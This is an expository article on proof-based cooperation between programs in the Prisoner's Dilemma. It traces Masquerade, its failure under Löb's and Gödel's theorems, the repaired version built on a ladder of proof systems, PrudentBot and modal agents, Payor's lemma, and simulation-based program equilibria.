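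orthonormal raised one weakness in a note to the post. The program insists on the best deal that Y would accept from any of the simple programs, or else makes no deal. Two such programs with different favourites reach none. Suppose two friends want to meet, and each prefers a different café. Meeting at X's favourite pays X 3 and Y 2, meeting at Y's favourite pays X 2 and Y 3, and missing each other pays nothing. Each program would go along with a simple program that always went to the other café. But when they face each other, each tries to prove that the other will give way, and neither can. If their default is the equilibrium in which both choose at random, they average 1.2 each, less than either would get by yielding.

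Readers found the same problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma once they allowed random choices. An opponent might offer to cooperate 99% of the time if X always cooperates. X would average 49.6 by accepting, compared with 30 from mutual defection. But according to orthonormal, X refuses if the opponent would have always cooperated had that been the only way to get X's cooperation. One reader concluded that X should try its second-best deal when the best one fails the sanity check. orthonormal agreed that a program has to strike a balance, because it gets worse terms from flexible opponents if it gives way too easily and no deal with stubborn ones if it never does.

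### What FairBot cannot prove

Part 3.5 reports that the proof of mutual cooperation, which all these objections accept, does not work. Vladimir Slepnev had sensed the problem at once. Because the program no longer seemed to deserve the name TDT, orthonormal renamed it **Masquerade** and called the simple strategies it tests **masks**. Each mask searches for a proof that its opponent will make a particular move. It makes one move if it finds a proof and another, or the same one, if it doesn't. The mask FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. **AntiFairBot** defects if it finds such a proof, and otherwise cooperates. These are the conditional cooperator and the contrarian, with their behaviour now specified for when the search finds no proof.

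Suppose Masquerade plays against FairBot. For the Löb argument to begin, FairBot must be able to prove that Masquerade will choose a mask that cooperates. It can prove that the CooperateBot and FairBot masks each earn 50 against it. It must also prove that no other mask earns 70, which would require FairBot to cooperate with a defector. Nothing of the kind will happen, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent cooperates. But FairBot cannot prove this about itself, even for the simplest opponent:

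1. DefectBot's only instruction is to defect, so FairBot can easily prove that DefectBot defects.
2. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if it also found a proof that DefectBot cooperates.
3. To prove that it defects, FairBot must therefore prove that no such false proof exists.
4. That amounts to proving that its own axioms are consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

orthonormal adds that FairBot could not prove itself unexploitable without becoming exploitable. Löb's theorem shows why. If FairBot could prove "if there is a proof that DefectBot cooperates, then DefectBot cooperates", it would also have a proof that DefectBot cooperates. It would then cooperate with DefectBot.

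This stops the comparison of masks. DefectBot actually earns 30 against FairBot, but neither program can prove that it doesn't earn 70. FairBot therefore cannot prove that Masquerade will pick a cooperating mask, so it defects. Masquerade could ignore any mask whose payoff it can't prove, but FairBot would then have to prove that Masquerade won't find a proof that DefectBot earns 70, which again requires proving consistency. The same obstacle prevents two copies of Masquerade from cooperating.

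### Repairs that did not work

One remedy is to give FairBot a stronger proof system than Masquerade, or let it search for much longer proofs. FairBot can then check everything that Masquerade might find and prove that Masquerade will choose a cooperating mask. This does not help Masquerade against its copy, since neither can be stronger than the other. orthonormal tried using a weak system to compare masks and a strong one for the masks themselves and the sanity check. That version cooperated with FairBot but failed against itself, because the weak system could not prove that this version cooperated with FairBot.

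In another approach, each program acts on the first proof it finds. A program cannot prove that a proof of a false statement will never turn up, but given enough time it can prove that a particular proof comes first. This works only if every search ends with a proof, and neither search does when AntiFairBot plays FairBot. If FairBot proved that AntiFairBot cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and AntiFairBot could prove this and defect. So with consistent axioms and unlimited searches, neither program finds a proof, and FairBot defects while AntiFairBot cooperates. Proving this outcome requires a stronger proof system than theirs.

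orthonormal considered leaving AntiFairBot out, since no realistic opponent would make it a better mask than both FairBot and DefectBot. But Masquerade needs those two masks to play sensibly, and the comparison between them is already stuck. A modified FairBot could look for proofs of cooperation and of defection, and copy whichever it finds. It would provably defect against DefectBot. Against its copy, however, the Löb argument works equally well for mutual defection, and the result depends on which proof comes first.

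In the comments, orthonormal tried giving the search for cooperation a long head start. This made the comparison of masks provable and seemed to work for a while, but then the sanity check failed. A proof that Masquerade cooperates was no longer enough to make the modified FairBot cooperate, because that also required showing that there was no shorter proof that Masquerade defects.

A reader suggested avoiding the circle by dropping the sanity check. Masquerade would then find the best mask and play its move without checking how the opponent treats Masquerade itself. orthonormal called this program **TrustingBot** and argued that a true TDT agent would exploit it. Such an agent cooperates with FairBot, so TrustingBot picks the FairBot mask and cooperates, and the agent can defect against TrustingBot itself and take 70.

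The timeless program of Part III would not do this, because it too chooses among masks, and the best mask against TrustingBot is the conditional cooperator. But a program that cooperates only when its opponent's code is exactly FairBot's would get TrustingBot to cooperate and then defect against it. Masquerade with its sanity check would look for a proof that this program cooperates, find none, and defect.

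Another reader proposed a program that does no proof search and cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot. It cooperates with its copy, and it always reaches an answer if its opponent does. orthonormal rejected it because it gives up 20 points against CooperateBot. The reader replied that Masquerade would fare badly in a tournament full of such programs, since it exploits CooperateBot and they would therefore defect against it. orthonormal answered that no program can secure every chance of cooperation without being exploitable, since some opponent might cooperate only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. An opponent can also easily exploit the proposed program by cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against everyone else.

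Seeing no fix, orthonormal decided to "halt, melt, and catch fire", Yudkowsky's phrase for abandoning a failed line of thought. The proof that two copies of FairBot cooperate still held, because FairBot has no masks to compare. orthonormal remained optimistic for this reason, and suggested that some variant of playing chicken with the proof system might supply what Masquerade lacked.

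## The repaired program and the research that followed

Masquerade failed because each program had to show that some search would never turn up a false proof, and no program can show this about its own proof system. A program can show this about a weaker system, so Part 3.75 repairs Masquerade by having the programs search through a series of systems, each stronger than the last.

### A ladder of proof systems

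The lowest rung is Peano arithmetic, or PA. The next, PA+1, adds an axiom stating that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds an axiom stating that PA+1 is consistent, and so on upwards. Each system proves everything the lower ones prove, and also proves that they are consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. The programs search a fixed number of rungs, and five are enough.

orthonormal then makes two changes. Masquerade now tests only two masks, DefectBot and FairBot. AntiFairBot had to go because its match with FairBot had proved so hard to settle. The other change is that FairBot works its way up the ladder. At each rung it takes these steps:

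1. Search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. If there is one, cooperate.
2. Search for a proof that the opponent defects against it. If there is one, defect.
3. Otherwise, go up a rung.

If FairBot reaches the top without a proof, it defects.

PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, the step where the earlier proof failed. The order of the two searches matters when FairBot meets its copy. Each program looks for a proof of cooperation first, so the Löb argument works in PA and both cooperate before either looks for a proof of defection.

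Masquerade uses the ladder too. For each mask, it looks for a proof of the moves that the mask and the opponent would make against each other, starting in PA. It then picks the mask that earns more. If that mask earns no more than mutual defection would, Masquerade defects at once. Otherwise it runs the sanity check, searching the ladder for a proof that the opponent makes the same move against Masquerade as against the mask. On the Primer's payoffs, the results are these:

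| Opponent | DefectBot mask earns | FairBot mask earns | Masquerade | Opponent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 70 | 50 | defects | cooperates |
| DefectBot | 30 | 30 | defects | defects |
| FairBot | 30 | 50 | cooperates | cooperates |
| Masquerade | 30 | 50 | cooperates | cooperates |

Against CooperateBot, the DefectBot mask does better, and PA easily proves that CooperateBot will treat Masquerade as it treats DefectBot. Against DefectBot, neither mask beats mutual defection, so Masquerade doesn't run a sanity check.

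Masquerade's cooperation with FairBot is harder to prove. PA+2 can prove what each mask earns against FairBot, so PA+3 can prove that Masquerade picks the FairBot mask and reaches the sanity check. Each program then cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, and Löb's theorem yields both proofs in PA+3. When Masquerade meets its copy, PA+4 can prove that each has picked the FairBot mask, and the same argument works in PA+4.

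### Checking the proof

orthonormal asked readers to look for mistakes, and Wei Dai raised two doubts. One was about proof lengths. FairBot can start its second search only if the first one ends, so it must stop at some maximum length. With such a limit, the Löb argument might fail, because a system could just manage to prove the two if-then statements and have no room left for the conclusion. Benja Fallenstein replied that the problem disappears if the programs consult an oracle about provability, and expected the argument to work for large enough limits as well, though without checking this in detail. orthonormal had oracles in mind, and planned to write up a version with limits in which exponentially longer searches take the place of stronger systems.

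Wei Dai's other doubt was more serious. In the match with FairBot, PA+3 has to prove that if PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, then FairBot cooperates. But FairBot searches the lower systems first and would defect if it found a proof there that Masquerade defects. PA+3 can prove that the lower systems don't contradict themselves. It isn't obvious how it could prove that they don't contradict PA+3, since that seems to require proving its own consistency. orthonormal conceded that this was "a real problem".

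Fallenstein solved it with an argument by contradiction that PA+3 can carry out:

1. Suppose PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, yet FairBot defects.
2. FairBot must then have found a proof in PA+2 or below that Masquerade defects. That proof is correct, because if Masquerade did cooperate, PA+2 could prove this too and would be inconsistent. So Masquerade defects.
3. Masquerade would have cooperated if PA+3 had proved that FairBot cooperates. So there is a statement that PA+3 does not prove. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA+3 is consistent.
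4. But PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, by the supposition, and also that it defects, because it proves everything PA+2 does. So PA+3 is inconsistent, which contradicts step 3.

The argument works because it derives the consistency of PA+3 from the supposition rather than assuming it. orthonormal went through the argument and accepted it.

### A simpler rival and the "slow" opponents

Wei Dai also asked whether Masquerade needed to be so complicated, and proposed **OpportunisticBot**, which tests no masks. It runs a short search for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects if it finds one. If it doesn't, it runs a much longer search for one, then cooperates if that succeeds and defects if it fails.

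CooperateBot's cooperation has a very short proof, so OpportunisticBot defects against it. Two OpportunisticBots cooperate. If the short search proved that the copy cooperates, both programs would defect and the proof would be false. The short search therefore finds nothing, and both programs go on to the long search. The long search can verify that the short search fails by checking every short proof, so the Löb argument applies. OpportunisticBot also cooperates with FairBot, by the same argument.

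orthonormal's counterexample was **SlowCooperateBot**, which first asks whether PA+1 proves that 2 + 2 = 3. It would defect if so, but since there is no such proof, it always cooperates. The pointless question makes its cooperation hard to prove, so OpportunisticBot finds the proof only in its second search and cooperates, getting 50 instead of 70. Masquerade defects, because it eventually proves that SlowCooperateBot also cooperates with the DefectBot mask.

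Wei Dai thought this comparison unfair, since Masquerade had stronger systems to search. Wei Dai argued that with equal resources there would also be a **SlowFairBot**, which wastes time in the same way and then behaves like FairBot. OpportunisticBot would cooperate with it, while Masquerade would run out of rungs and defect. orthonormal agreed that Masquerade as written would end in mutual defection here, and suggested capping the mask searches at a lower rung than the sanity check. orthonormal still preferred Masquerade because OpportunisticBot can lose by searching too long. Against SlowCooperateBot, OpportunisticBot would have earned 70 if it had stopped after the first search.

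Settling this dispute required a standard for comparing programs, and orthonormal proposed one based on regret. A programmer regrets a match if a special instruction for that one opponent would have earned more. orthonormal excused regrets that a search of higher rungs would have prevented, and didn't count losses to opponents that punish a program for how it treats someone else. An optimal program would leave its programmer with no other regrets.

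Masquerade fails this test, as orthonormal soon noticed. **StupidBot** cooperates with any program that PA+4 can prove cooperates with FairBot. Masquerade meets this condition, and the two programs cooperate. But StupidBot never checks how Masquerade treats StupidBot itself, so Masquerade would have earned 70 with an added instruction to defect against StupidBot.

### PrudentBot

orthonormal is the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, describes what came next. LaVictoire taught Masquerade to the other participants at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and their attempts to improve it led to a general class of programs called **modal agents**. Near the end of the workshop, Paul Christiano designed the best of them, PrudentBot. LaVictoire posted a draft paper that June, and the finished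 version is Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

A modal agent bases its move only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. Formally, X is a modal agent if, for every opponent Z,

X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(Z cooperates with X, Z cooperates with Y₁, …, Z cooperates with Yₙ),

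where the Ys are simpler modal agents and the formula φ uses each of these statements only inside a provability box, □. FairBot's formula is just □(Z cooperates with FairBot). CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats two programs that always behave alike differently if their code differs.

PrudentBot cooperates if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
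- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable if PA proves only true statements. The second stops it from cooperating with programs that cooperate with every opponent.

Two modal agents' formulas completely determine their moves against each other, and there is a way to calculate the moves without searching for proofs. It evaluates the formulas level by level, using what logicians call Kripke semantics. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each higher level, a statement counts as provable in PA if it is true at all the lower levels. For PA+1, level 0 doesn't count, because PA's consistency fails there. The moves eventually stop changing, and the moves they settle on are the real ones. PrudentBot's moves against the same four kinds of opponent are these:

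| Opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot at level 1, which PrudentBot takes into account from level 2 on. DefectBot fails the first condition immediately. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with DefectBot at level 0 but defect from level 1 on, so they meet the second condition only because PA+1 excludes level 0. If both conditions used PA, PrudentBot would defect against a copy of itself.

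This FairBot is the original version, which searches only in PA. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post that announced the draft, LaVictoire explains that the repaired Masquerade is also a modal agent, but it cooperates only with more complicated versions of FairBot. PrudentBot succeeds with a two-line rule because it never compares payoffs. It keeps Masquerade's test of how the opponent treats DefectBot.

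Barasz and colleagues prove that a test of this kind is necessary. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA can then also prove that FairBot cooperates with the agent, so the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

Two PrudentBots can cooperate while using different systems, but only some combinations work. LaVictoire told a reader who asked about this that each bot's system for the second condition must be able to prove the consistency of the other bot's system for the first. A PrudentBot with PA and PA+1 would therefore defect against one with PA+1 and PA+2. LaVictoire would submit a version that uses PA for the first condition and a much stronger system for the second, which lets it cooperate with more partners without making it less safe.

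To explain why a program should exploit CooperateBot, Barasz and colleagues describe a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it doesn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by going out and spreading it. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that something can cooperate without responding to anyone's choice. The argument is less convincing when CooperateBot stands for a trusting person, although concern for that person may change the payoffs so that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

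### No best program

PrudentBot is not optimal either, and Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding a modal agent that is.

If two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Therefore, no modal agent can do best against every opponent.

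**JustBot**, like StupidBot, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that could distinguish JustBot from FairBot could safely defect against JustBot, but the two always behave alike, so no modal agent can treat them differently.

The last obstacle is that a modal agent consults only finitely many rungs. **WaitFairBot** is a FairBot whose cooperation cannot be proved below a chosen rung. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with a WaitFairBot whose rung is high enough. They only sketch the proof because it had grown too long for a minor result. They leave open whether a weaker standard of optimality could still be useful.

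A reader of the announcement found a family of opponents that seems less contrived. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level simulates its opponent against the level below and copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and the pattern continues at every higher level. A program that gave up 20 points at one level could have mutual cooperation at all the higher ones. LaVictoire accepted the loss because he expected to meet CooperateBots more often than these higher-level opponents.

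### From unlimited proofs to running programs

Barasz and colleagues mostly ignore limits on computing because logicians have versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Critch (2016) proved a version for agents with bounded resources and used it to show that such agents can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without comparing code. This supports the answer orthonormal and Fallenstein gave to Wei Dai's first doubt, but a bounded search can still take far too long. LaVictoire advised against entering a proof-searching program in a LessWrong tournament, announced on the same day as the draft, because the program would run out of time.

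The programs people did enter were much cruder. In Filan, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, recalls that many entries in that tournament looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, took part in a later contest on the forecasting site Manifold, which required short JavaScript programs. Many entries cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string that seemed to promise cooperation. Neither contest tested the theory, since hardly any program reasoned about what its opponent would do.

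A simpler proof of cooperation came in 2023. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, replaced Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor. It says that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x:

1. x → (□x → x) is true whatever x is.
2. Therefore □x → □(□x → x).
3. By the assumption, □x → x.
4. The system has now proved □x → x, so □(□x → x) holds.
5. By the assumption again, x.

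To use the lemma, let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that if x is provable, then x is true. The lemma then shows that they all cooperate. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for one that first establishes Löb's theorem. The method works for groups of three or more.

Löb's theorem would also give x directly from step 3, so the two routes are close. Payor later added a note to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) saying that its five constructions might be closer to Löb's theorem than they had first seemed. But the lemma needs weaker assumptions about provability. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) argues that this could make it useful for agents that reason with probabilities, where Löb's theorem can fail.

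Modal agents do worse outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that, for any finite set of modal agents in this game, another modal agent beats them all. Even a player who picks an agent at random can therefore lose almost every time, and the game of choosing agents has no Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium exists once the definition allows the agents' own moves to be random.

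Oesterheld's alternative has programs run each other instead of using proofs. Simple simulation never ends, because each program starts a simulation of the other. In "Robust program equilibrium", Oesterheld avoids this by having the program cooperate with some small probability and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. Eventually one simulated program cooperates without simulating anyone, and its answer passes back up the chain. If the probability is 1%, the chain between two copies has about 100 links on average. The drawback is that the program cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time, and it also cooperates with CooperateBot. A reader of LaVictoire's announcement had already sketched a similar program.

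This construction covers only some two-player outcomes and doesn't in general extend to larger groups. Cooper and colleagues generalise it to any number of players. Their programs can sustain essentially the same outcomes as Tennenholtz's code-comparing programs if they share a source of random numbers, but simulation cannot sustain all of those outcomes without a shared source.

Both approaches aim at cooperation that survives harmless differences in code, but there is no standard definition of this robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who saw the work with Cooper and Conitzer at a conference found that strange. Two CliqueBots form a Nash equilibrium just as two PrudentBots do, so game theory's usual test does not distinguish the two pairs.
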